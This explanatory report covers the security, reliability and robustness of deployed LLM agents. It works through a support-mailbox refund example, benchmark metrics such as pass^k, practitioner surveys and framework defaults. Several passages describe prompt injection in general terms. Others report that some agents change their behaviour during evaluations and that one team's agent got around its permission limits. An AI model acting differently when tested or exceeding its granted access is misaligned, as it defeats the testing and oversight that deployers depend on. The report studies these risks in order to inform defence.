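# Security, Reliability and Robustness of LLM Agents in Real-World Deployment

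## What is an LLM agent, and what changes when it is deployed?

An LLM agent is a software system in which a large language model (LLM) repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out with a tool and reads the result. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Once software connects it to a company database or an email account, the model can look up information, change records and send messages. Organisations already use such agents to process documents, answer customer queries and write software, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government.

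In an LLM agent, a language model chooses the next step. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of steps in advance and the model only carries out some of them. Because the model chooses the steps, an agent can handle requests that its designers did not foresee, but nobody can list beforehand everything it will do. This makes its behaviour hard to guarantee once a deployer (the person or organisation that puts the agent to use and decides what it may access) lets it act on real accounts.

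### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how an agent works using the example of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model first assembles a prompt, a text containing the standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message, which ends the loop, or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. One user request can trigger hundreds of tool calls before the final message.

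To query a database or make a payment, the model writes the name of a tool and the values to give it, and ordinary software runs the call. A deployer can therefore make that software check each call before running it, for example to block payments above a limit.

In Codex, the model retains nothing between calls, so the software resends the whole history each time. The company's instructions, the user's words and the output of every tool reach the model in one prompt. A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, which can omit early details.

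### The parts around the model

The instructions define the model's job and the rules that apply. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* suggests basing them on a company's existing operating procedures and policy documents. The guide also distinguishes tools that fetch data, such as a customer database search, from tools that take actions, such as sending an email or updating a record.

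Within a single run, an agent's memory is just the growing prompt. Some agents also save notes and load them in later runs, so an email from Monday can affect a decision on Thursday.

Credentials are the keys or tokens an agent uses to prove its identity to other services, and they set the outer limit of what it can do. Deployers often grant too much access. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of an email assistant with write access to any inbox.

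The framework is the software that supplies the loop and connects the model to its tools, memory and permissions. Papers also call it a "harness" or "scaffold", but Reid and colleagues use "harness" for the software that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the modules that add tools and memory. Frameworks save developers a lot of work, but Anthropic warns that they can hide the actual prompts and responses, and that wrong assumptions about how a framework works are a common source of error.

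### One refund request

From here on, we use the example of an agent that answers a company's support mailbox. Under the refund policy in its instructions, the company refunds damaged goods within 30 days of delivery, and a member of staff must approve any refund over $200. Its tools let it search customer records, look up orders, issue refunds, send email and pass a case to a person. Suppose a customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for her $40 back.

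1. The framework puts the instructions, the tool descriptions and the email into a prompt and sends it to the model.
2. The model replies with a request to search the customer records for the sender's address. The framework runs the search with the company's credentials and appends the result, which shows two recent orders.
3. The model asks for the order with the kettle in it. The order system returns a price of $40 and a delivery date nine days ago.
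4. The model requests a $40 refund on that order. The framework checks that the amount is under $200 and passes the request to the payment system, which moves the money and returns a confirmation.
5. The model writes a reply to the customer, the framework sends it, and the loop ends.

Researchers call this sequence of actions and results a trajectory. A second run on the same email may produce a different trajectory, because language models generate text partly at random. The agent might request a photograph of the kettle first, or open the wrong order.

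The details are invented, but the use is ordinary. Anthropic names customer support as one of two especially promising applications and mentions refunds among the actions an agent can take. Cautious firms give their agents less authority. Reid and colleagues spoke with a selection of companies in mid-2026 and report that some organisations hold their customer-facing agents to a fixed handbook and have them decline to answer when they find no relevant source. The Australian Signals Directorate goes further and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which seems to rule out an agent that reads customer records and pays out money.

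### Wrong answers and wrong actions

*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin et al., 2025) uses holiday planning to show what an agent adds to a language model. A language model can write the best travel plan, while an agent can also buy the tickets and book the hotels. If a written plan has the wrong date, the traveller has a chance to notice before paying, but an agent working from that date has already made the booking by the time anyone looks.

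Wrong answers do harm too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) mentions a New York City government chatbot that gave illegal business advice, but a person had to follow that advice before it had any effect. An agent can act without that step. If the support agent misreads the refund policy, the company has already paid the wrong person and can reverse the payment only after discovering the error.

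The agent's closing message doesn't reliably show whether this has happened. Because the payment and the reply are separate events, the agent can send an email announcing a refund that the payment system rejected. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents that handle payment-card requests, records the agent's tool calls so that the grader can compare them with what the agent told the caller.

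Mistakes also carry forward inside the loop. If the search in step 2 returns the wrong customer, the $40 goes to that customer even if every later step is correct given what came before.

Actions vary in how much damage they can do. OpenAI recommends rating every tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can write data or only read it, whether its effects are reversible, which permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The order lookup is low risk, and the refund tool is higher. OpenAI also says a human should oversee large refunds until people have confidence in the agent. Rating each tool separately can miss risks that come from combining them. A search of customer records changes nothing, but an agent that also has the email tool can leak those records.

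### Functionality, reliability, robustness and security

Functionality is the ability to do the task at all. Suppose the refund tool cannot split a payment across two cards. The agent passes these cases to staff every time, however the customer phrases the request, and gives nothing away to fraudsters. It is dependable and safe, but it cannot do this part of the job.

Reliability is correct behaviour sustained over repeated use under the expected conditions. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, uses an international standard's definition, which also refers to given conditions and a given period of time. The support agent is unreliable if it handles the kettle email correctly nine times but refunds the other order on the tenth, with the same email and the same records. The nine correct runs show that it is able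 to do the task, and no attack caused the tenth to fail.

Robustness is how well performance holds when inputs, tools or surroundings differ from those expected. Rabanser and colleagues give examples that also apply to a support desk, such as a customer writing "end my plan" where the tests used "cancel my subscription", or a database returning dates in a new format. An agent that reads 3 April as 4 March may conclude that the 30 days have run out and refuse a valid claim, although it handled every such claim correctly the week before.

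An agent can also be robust without being reliable. Rabanser and colleagues calculate robustness as the success rate under changed conditions divided by the success rate under normal ones, capped at 1. An agent that handles 80% of refund requests correctly under both conditions scores a perfect 1, even though it gets one in five wrong.

Security is the protection of data, accounts and systems against people who deliberately try to misuse the agent. An agent can serve every honest customer well and still be insecure. The attack most specific to agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where an agent will read it and words it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. A fraudster may also simply lie about a parcel. The weakness may also be outside the model. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component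 in a support-ticket system and moves from there to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Writers draw these boundaries differently. Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" more broadly to cover consistency over repeated runs, robustness, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success) and safety (limits on how bad a failure can be). They exclude deliberate attacks. NIST counts resilience as part of security but notes that it overlaps with robustness.

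Robustness and security overlap, since a strange email and a malicious one can contain the same words, but an attacker chooses those words deliberately. If one phrasing in ten thousand makes the agent pay out wrongly, honest customers will rarely use it, and it will barely change the score on a robustness test. An attacker who finds that phrasing will send it repeatedly. An average score over ordinary variations therefore cannot replace a security test.

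### Test conditions and deployment conditions

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test for support agents, shows what a benchmark keeps fixed. It has 165 tasks set in a mock shop and a mock airline. The shop has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 15 tools. A language model plays the customer from a written brief, and the agent must follow a policy document. At the end, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent's messages contained the required information.

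The task briefs were rewritten until no ambiguity remained, so that each task would have only one correct outcome. Each shop task was run more than 40 times in the process. Real customers follow no such brief. They forget the order number, ask for two incompatible things or change their minds halfway.

Simulated customers may be a weak substitute for real ones even within the test. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found differences in behaviour between humans and simulated customers on the same 165 tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated users are unreliable proxies for human users.

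The database check also has a gap, which Yao and colleagues acknowledge. If an agent processes a return without first getting the customer's confirmation, it has broken the policy and the customer may complain, but the run still counts as a success because the final database looks right.

Tests also start from a clean state, which researchers need in order to compare agents fairly. *VAmoS Bench* gives every call its own new copy of the card service and its database, so an error in one call cannot affect the next. At the support mailbox, by contrast, a mistaken refund stays in the accounts, and a wrong note stays in the customer's record, where the agent will read it next month.

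The systems around a deployed agent change too. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. Bolin points out that an MCP server can change its list of tools mid-conversation.

Most support benchmarks assume a single user with an honest request. *FraudBench* (2026) makes this point about an earlier banking test with roughly 700 internal documents, which measured only whether agents completed legitimate requests. In *FraudBench*, the caller is a fraudster, and the right result may be a refusal. A support mailbox receives both honest and fraudulent requests, with no labels to distinguish them. Some senders are also software, as Reid and colleagues observe that consumers' own agents have started to use companies' services.

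An agent with a high test score can still make many mistakes in deployment because it handles more cases. At 99% accuracy, an agent that processes 1,000 refund requests a day makes about ten mistakes. The agent may also behave differently when it is not being tested. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that some agents change their behaviour during evaluations.

### Who is involved

Five parties have a hand in what the support agent does, and each controls a different part of it.

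| Party | What it controls | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's training and updates | The AI company whose model processes the emails |
| Framework author | The loop, the tool connections and the default permissions | The developer of the agent software |
| Deployer | Instructions, tools, credentials and approval limits | The company that owns the mailbox |
| User | The request | The customer with the cracked kettle |
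| Outsider | Any text or data that reaches the agent | A fraudster, or the writer of a document that a customer forwards |

One organisation can fill several of these roles, but Reid and colleagues describe a growing market of suppliers who sell finished agents, so a company can deploy one without employing anyone who could build it. Knowledge and control are also split between the roles. The model provider has never seen the refund policy, the framework author does not know which customers dispute their bills, and the deployer usually cannot retrain the model. NIST warns that a developer and a deployer may see the same system's trustworthiness differently.

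Reid and colleagues argue that every agent should have an identifiable party who answers for its actions, the business process it runs and the limits on it. In the refund example, the obvious candidate is the deployer, which chose to give the agent access to the payment system and is the only company involved that the customer can write to.

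## Why do builders put function before security and reliability?

Companies build agents mainly to save time. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners why they had built their deployed agents, and 80% named higher productivity while 12% named reducing risk. Programmers also often leave security out of the instruction files they write for their coding agents. In *Agent READMEs*, Li and Kashiwa (2025) examined 2,303 of these files and found test procedures in about 76% of them, implementation details in 71% and security requirements in only 15%. The gap is large, although some of these developers may enforce security elsewhere, for example in access settings.

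Common explanations are that benchmarks report average success, that correctness takes a lot of work to check, that frameworks come with permissive defaults, and that nobody is responsible for the whole system. Each explanation fits some builders better than others. Teams with agents in real use worry a great deal about reliability, and the work they put off is mostly security.

### What production teams report

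Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in full production and six with agents in pilots, and collected 306 valid survey responses. The survey figures here come from the 86 responses about deployed systems (in production or pilot use). Every question was optional, so some percentages are based on about 60 answers and others on fewer than 30.

Only 29 respondents ranked their difficulties. Of these, 38% put "core technical performance" first, a category that covers reliability and robustness but also speed, scale and computing resources. Another 17% put compliance and user trust first, and one respondent (3%) put transparency and governance first.

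The survey had no separate category for security. It grouped defence against manipulation with testing and with connections to older systems, so the ranking can't show how much respondents worried about attackers. The interviews are better evidence. Teams said they currently put quality and correctness before security, and they expected the system's design to keep it secure, for example by allowing the agent only to read data. Pan and colleagues attribute the low priority to where these agents work, not to teams dismissing security. About 52% of the surveyed systems mainly serve the company's own employees, who are less likely than strangers to attack them and can catch mistakes.

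That is only partly reassuring, because 69% of the systems retrieve confidential or sensitive data. The interviewed teams protect privacy largely through contracts. One healthcare team has an agreement that bars its model provider from training on patient data. Such a contract does not prevent the agent from sending a record to the wrong person.

The evidence has limits. Pan and colleagues found many participants through their professional networks, events and an online course on agents, and the interviewed teams were concentrated in the Americas. Company policy limited who could talk. The main results cover only deployed systems, so they leave out teams that gave up before launch, who might have had the most to say about reliability. Everything is self-reported, and nobody inspected the agents. Pan and colleagues recommend treating the results as qualitative evidence of how practitioners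 work rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

### Benchmarks and the average score

Developers who want to show progress need a number. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that most public leaderboards still rank agents mainly by a single outcome score. SWE-bench, for example, ranks coding agents by the percentage of software issues they resolve. An agent that resolves 71% of issues but leaks a password would rank above one that resolves 70% without a security failure.

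Averages also hide inconsistency. Some benchmarks run each task several times, but *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) argues that they mostly do so to get a more stable average and don't report how the damage varies between runs. In its tests, models from every family caused damage, but no model did so in every run of the same task, so an agent can pass a safety test by luck.

Research papers lean towards technical measures as well. Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, reviewed 84 papers published between January 2023 and April 2025:

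| Type of measure | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Technical, such as success rate or speed | 83% |
| Safety and governance, including robustness | 53% |
| Human-centred, such as trust or usability | 30% |
| Economic, such as cost savings | 30% |
| Any measurement over a longer period | 5% |

More than half of the papers did look at safety in some form, although a single metric was enough for a paper to count. The numbers are also rough. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues report technical metrics in 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry papers, but in only 83% of all papers together.

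Researchers have since built many more safety benchmarks, but these are often separate from tests of function. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour, 24 of which measure safety alone. A support agent that refused every refund might do well on such a test. *AgentAtlas* (2026) audits 15 agent benchmarks and concludes that each measures one aspect of behaviour, so a deployer would have to combine several to evaluate an agent fully.

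All this probably affects researchers and model providers more than deployers. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 evaluated their agents without a benchmark set (a fixed collection of tasks with expected answers). They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system on real users. They also chose their models by trying them on their own work. Leaderboards may have influenced which models were available, but these teams weren't building agents to rank highly on them.

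### Correctness is slow and costly to check

Teams often skip benchmarks because they are hard to build. Regulated fields have little public data, and Pan and colleagues describe teams that spent months collecting and labelling their own. One company adapts its agent to each client's tools and dialect, so a test written for one client is little use for the next. Five of the 20 teams built a benchmark, and four of those teams used material they already had, such as logs and support tickets.

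Programmers can compile and test the code an agent writes within minutes. Most other agents' work can't be tested this quickly. A team with an insurance agent learns about some errors only after money has been lost or a patient's approval has been delayed. Many teams therefore rely on people to check their agent's work. Of the 31 respondents who answered a question about checking, 74% do this and 52% use another language model as a judge. The interviewed teams that used a model as a judge also had people review some of its verdicts.

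Saved time is far easier to measure than security or reliability. A company whose agent answers support emails can see within a week how many emails the agent closed and how long each took. It will find a mistaken refund only when somebody checks the accounts, since a customer who wrongly receives $40 is unlikely to complain.

Rare errors also take many runs to find. If the agent mishandles one refund in a hundred, and the runs are independent, testers need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At five minutes per check, that is 25 hours of work for one kind of email, and testers may have to start again if the model changes.

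This explains fairly well why teams test reliability less than they would like. It is less convincing for security, because some of the most useful precautions need no measurement. For example, a deployer can limit the refund tool to the current customer's own orders without first estimating how often the agent would try to refund someone else's.

### Permissive defaults

If a new framework lets the agent call every tool by default, a developer can have a working demonstration the same afternoon. A framework that requires a permission for each tool takes longer to set up, so the developer may try a different one.

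Several popular frameworks have permissive defaults. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen and found that none has built-in authorisation, a check on whether the agent may make a particular tool call. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model and read the code of the other two. In all three, a hijacked agent's calls go through unless the developer has added a check. In the refund example, the deployer would have to program the $200 limit.

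The Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting agents to tools, did somewhat better. Its authorisation rules tie each access token to one server, but they don't narrow an agent's permissions when it passes work to another agent.

Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells access control for agents, so they have a commercial interest in finding this gap. But they cite independent work that reached a similar conclusion about an overlapping set of frameworks. They also acknowledge that none of the three frameworks claims to be an authorisation system.

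By contrast, all 21 production systems studied in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) give people some part in security decisions. The systems include Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as which folders the agent may open. Fifteen ask for approval of individual actions, and 14 let users write rules. These figures count the systems that offer each mechanism and don't show how many users leave it switched on.

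Product defaults also vary widely. Aider, a coding tool, comes with no sandbox (a sealed-off environment that limits what a program can reach), while Codex runs in a container cut off from the network. Wang and colleagues consider the open approach convenient but prone to incidents, and the closed one safe but obstructive. Users can also loosen strict settings as they work. One request to reorganise some code can trigger dozens of approval prompts, and a user tired of them clicks "always allow". The agent's permissions then grow over time, and nothing reduces them.

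Of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 didn't inherit a framework's defaults because they wrote their own software and called the model directly. They wanted to fit the agent to their internal systems and found the basic loop simple to write, and some companies' security policies ruled out certain external libraries. But about 61% of the survey respondents used a framework, so defaults could matter much more outside the interviewed group. It is plausible that permissive frameworks attract more users, but neither Dantuluri and Sundi nor Wang and colleagues measured this.

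### What developers disclose

The AI Agent Index is the most complete public record of deployed agents. Its latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documents 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information on each agent, eight of them about safety and evaluation.

| What the public record contains | Number of agents (of 30) |
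|---|---|
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Any internal safety results | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, beyond its underlying model | 4 |
| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |

Across all 30 agents, 135 of the 240 safety entries are empty. The gap is most worrying for the agents that act with the least supervision. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, only four of the 13 agents at the highest levels of autonomy have any published safety evaluation of the agent itself. A safety report on the underlying model is a poor substitute, because much of an agent's behaviour depends on its tools, memory and permissions.

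Developers publish plenty about what their products can do, but much of it describes features. Measured results are scarce for both capability and safety. Nine agents have capability scores, while five have internal safety results. The difference is real, but smaller than the general complaint about secrecy would suggest.

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), which presented the first edition, also found ample information about capabilities but little about safety. The researchers have since changed the entry criteria and most of the questions, so comparing the two editions can't show whether disclosure has improved.

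A blank entry in the Index may mean that the developer never tested the agent, or that it tested the agent and kept the results private. Staufer and colleagues used public information and ran no tests. They invited every company to correct its entry, but only 23% replied and only four sent substantive comments. The University of Cambridge's press statement, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, therefore goes further than the Index supports when it accuses developers of withholding evidence of their safety practices. Eighteen of the 30 agents are covered by a programme through which outsiders can report security flaws, so many developers are doing at least something about security.

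Deployers can compare products' features before buying, but they usually can't compare how safely the products work. Why the safety information is missing makes little difference to them.

### Divided responsibility and incentives

Staufer and colleagues use HubSpot's Breeze to show how control of an agent is split between companies. A business fills in templates to create an agent, HubSpot supplies the software that runs it, and OpenAI supplies the model. HubSpot can't foresee every use of the product, and the business can't inspect how the model behaves. Platforms for building agents, such as Zapier and Salesforce, generally offer safeguards as optional modules, while consumer products more often have them built in.

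If a framework author adds a compulsory approval step to every payment, some users will complain or leave. The losses that the step prevents would have fallen on deployers, so the author gains little from it. A deployer pays for its own mistaken refunds, so it has a strong reason to care about reliability. It has a weaker reason to spend money on security, because a serious breach may never happen, and if customer records leak, the customers bear part of the harm.

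But deployers can't always pass the blame to a supplier. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues cite a case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong fare information from its AI assistant.

If divided responsibility is the problem, companies that make both the model and the agent should do better, and the Index offers some support for this. Only four agents have their own safety reports (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use), and all four come from companies that also make the model. Claude Code is the only agent with all eight safety fields filled in. Platforms for business agents, most of which use other companies' models, have the largest share of blanks, at 66%.

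Still, control of the whole system is not enough to ensure fuller safety reporting. Moonshot AI makes its own models, but it tied with Manus for the least safety information, each reporting one field out of eight. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also large companies under close public scrutiny, which might explain their fuller reporting just as well.

### Giving up function for reliability

Most production teams limit what their agents can do, so they aren't simply putting function first. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 68% of the systems run at most 10 steps before a human intervenes, and 47% run fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 use fixed workflows. One insurance agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model works freely within each stage but can't change the order. Only one team lets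 its agent explore without such constraints, and that agent runs in a sandbox, with strict checks on its results.

Teams also accept other drawbacks. Six of the teams interviewed give their agents read-only access, so a person has to carry out whatever the agent recommends. Some keep an old model running alongside a new one because an upgrade can break prompts that worked before. A response time of minutes or longer is acceptable for 66% of the surveyed systems, so their builders can favour correctness over speed. Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations deliberately accept less capability in exchange for more control.

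Builders may have little choice, because agents still fail at many of the tasks they are built for. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on 150 customer-support tasks in a simulated shop for computer parts. GPT-5.2, the best model of December 2025, failed about 40% of them. In one task, the agent had to find support tickets that staff should reclassify as returns. A parent had written to ask for a refund because their son had bought something without permission, and the package had already arrived. GPT-5 retrieved the message but didn't recognise it as a return.

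Ritchie and colleagues take results like these as a sign that the 10-step limit reflects real weaknesses in the models. They work for Surge AI, which built the simulated shop. Newer models have also come out since, so the 40% failure rate is best read as a figure for late 2025. At that rate, though, function and reliability hardly competed, because a team that got its agent to read refund requests correctly would have improved both.

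Security is harder to get as a by-product of a cautious design. An agent that only reads data for employees has few ways to do damage, and most strangers can't reach it. But the refund agent has to move money, and anyone with an email address can write to it. About 40% of the systems in Pan and colleagues' survey mainly serve external customers, so agents of this kind are already common. Even careful access limits can fail. One interviewed team gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but found that the agent could still get around them when tools and documents had conflicting settings.

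## How dependable is an agent that scores well on a benchmark?

Suppose two suppliers each tell the company with the support mailbox that their agent handles 90% of test emails correctly. Agent A has a one in ten chance of getting any email wrong. Agent B handles nine kinds of email perfectly and always fails on the tenth, such as requests to split a refund across two cards. The company could send every split refund to staff and trust Agent B with the rest, but it would have to check every email Agent A handles.

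### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Developers of coding agents often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. This suits code because a programmer can test ten versions and keep one that works, but a support agent gets only one attempt per customer. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, with τ-bench, their simulated shop and airline.

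Pass^k and pass@k can both be calculated from the agent's success rate on each task. If the agent succeeds on a task with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all k attempts succeed with probability p^k. All k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass^k is the average of p^k over all tasks, and pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k. When k = 1, both equal the average success rate that most leaderboards show.

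| | Success rate on each task | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% on every task | 0.90 | above 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Agent B | 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Agent A's pass^8 is 0.43 (0.9^8) because its failures are spread evenly across the tasks. Agent B's stays at 0.90 however often it repeats the tasks, because it always fails the same ones. Any agent with 90% average success has a pass^8 between these two values. Agent A scores higher than Agent B on pass@8, which requires only one success in eight attempts.

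*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts this kind of test to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the average success rate and calls the ratio robustness. With k = 8, Agent A would score 0.48 and Agent B would score 1. The ratio actually measures consistency, because it compares repeated runs under the same conditions.

Testers don't know p, only that c out of n runs succeeded. Raising c/n to the power k gives an estimate that is too high on average, so Yao and colleagues count groups of k runs. Their estimate for a task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If four of five runs succeeded, there are ten ways to choose two runs, and six of them contain only successes. The estimate for pass^2 is therefore 0.60, whereas (4/5)^2 would give 0.64. The formula needs at least k runs of every task, so a high k requires many runs.

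In τ-bench, the task and the starting database stay the same between runs, but the simulated customer words its messages differently each time. An odd message from the customer may therefore lead to some of the failures. Yao and colleagues want this variation in the test because an agent should follow the policy however the conversation goes.

Researchers have since extended the test beyond the original 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, where the customer can also use tools, as in a technical support call. *SEATauBench* mentions a further version, τ³-bench, with banking tasks and spoken conversations. τ-trait gives the simulated customers different personalities, according to *CAST* (2026).

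Recent models still score much lower when every attempt has to succeed. In Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, GPT-5.5 was the best of 18 models on a set of business tasks, with a 52% rate of success on all five attempts (pass^5). Toloka, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, has never published the test cases, so outsiders can't check the result.

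### Errors over many steps

The same multiplication applies to the steps within a single run. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any wrong step ruins the result, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of an error-free run falls below 50% at the 69th step. To succeed on 90% of 100-step tasks, the agent would need an error rate of about 0.1% per step.

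This calculation assumes that no error can be repaired and that the chance of the next error is always 1%, whatever has happened so far. Both assumptions are often false for real agents.

Agents can recover from some mistakes. If the support agent opens the wrong order, notices that it doesn't contain a kettle and searches again, the customer never knows. If an agent that makes errors on 1% of steps repairs nine in ten of them this way, its rate of lasting errors drops to 0.1% per step, and its chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. But an agent can't undo some steps, such as a mistaken refund. *CAST* counts seven tools in τ-bench's shop that write to the database and eight that don't.

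Errors can also cluster. Suppose the agent misreads the refund policy in 1% of emails, gets every step wrong in those runs and makes no mistakes in the others. Each step still has a 99% average success rate, but 99% of the runs are now free of errors. A per-step average can conceal this clustering, so testers have to look at whole runs.

An agent may make errors more often as a long task goes on, for instance because the prompt fills up with old tool results. If the error rate climbs steadily from 1% at the first step to 3% at the hundredth, only about 13% of runs finish without an error. Rabanser and colleagues list how errors grow over long sessions as an open research question, as well as how an agent can safely restart from a saved state. Their own study can't settle how errors grow, since even the hardest category in GAIA, one of its two benchmarks, begins at six steps.

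### The Princeton reliability study

The usual engineering definition of reliability requires an agreed meaning of failure and a known mix of requests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser et al., Princeton University, ICML 2026) argues that agents have neither yet, and measures four aspects of an agent's behaviour instead.

| Dimension | What it covers | Formula for the score |
|---|---|---|
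| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | Average of the three parts |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with tool faults, changed data formats and rephrased requests | Accuracy under the change ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1, then averaged over the three changes |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0 |
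| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity) |

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

Outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs on a task. An agent that succeeds in all five of its runs scores 1, while four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the outcome was the same every time. To measure the consistency of actions, the team compares both which actions the agent took and their order.

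The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks:

- GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning.
- The τ-bench part uses 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Princeton mentions wrong answer keys, answers that contradict the airline's own policy and tasks set on dates that have already passed.

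According to the paper, each agent attempted every task five times, with the model's temperature (which controls how randomly it chooses words) set to zero where possible. The team had GPT-4o write five rephrased versions of each request, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. The team also made tool calls fail with probability 0.2, mostly through timeouts and server errors, and changed the names and formats in the data, so that "14:00:00" might become "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.

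The full results are on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Its pages for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 give these figures for τ-bench:

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.938 | 0.894 | 0.919 |
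| Robustness to rephrasing | 1.000 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Compliance with rules | 0.359 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Claude 3 Haiku was a small, cheap model even in 2024, so the table probably exaggerates progress. About five-sixths of the rise in the overall score, from 0.70 to 0.89, comes from better predictability alone.

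#### Consistency

Accuracy almost quadrupled between the oldest model and GPT-5.5, while outcome consistency rose by only 0.07. The tracker's percentages fit a total of 78 runs, or three for each of the 26 tasks, but not the 130 runs that five per task would make. If each task was run three times, Claude 3 Haiku had the same outcome in all three runs on 19 tasks, GPT-5.2 on 20 and GPT-5.5 on 21.

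By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.5, a recent model, must have solved 23 or 24 of the tasks at least once but only 18 or 19 every time, so its pass@3 is about 90% and its pass^3 about 70%. If its failures had been spread evenly, like Agent A's, its pass^3 would have been 50%. GPT-5.5 is closer to Agent B, which helps a deployer who can find out which requests it fails on.

Outcome consistency is most useful for comparing agents of similar accuracy, because an agent that fails a question five times out of five scores 1 on it, while a better agent that solves it twice in five attempts scores 0.04. On GAIA, consistency seems to have got worse. Princeton gives Claude 3 Haiku 0.84 and GPT-5.5 only 0.60, although Claude 3 Haiku answered 12.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 62.8%. Rabanser and colleagues observe that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and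 suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task. A simpler explanation is that the formula gives high scores to agents that fail every time.

*New Paper*, the team's summary of its preprint, reported much lower outcome consistency, between 30% and 75%. It used a formula that gave zero to any task on which the runs disagreed, even if four out of five had succeeded. Outside readers spotted the error, and the team corrected it for the final version.

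Agents also vary in how they carry out a task, tending to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. For GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, similarity between runs was 0.88 for the mix of actions and 0.82 for their order. This variation matters little to a customer, but it makes the company's procedures harder to audit.

#### Robustness

Averaged over both benchmarks, 12 of the 15 models scored at least 0.95 for handling tool failures, but these high scores may mostly reflect retries by the test software. In the team's published pseudocode, the software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70% on successive attempts. If the experiment ran that way, only about one injected fault in ten reached the agent, or about 2% of all calls.

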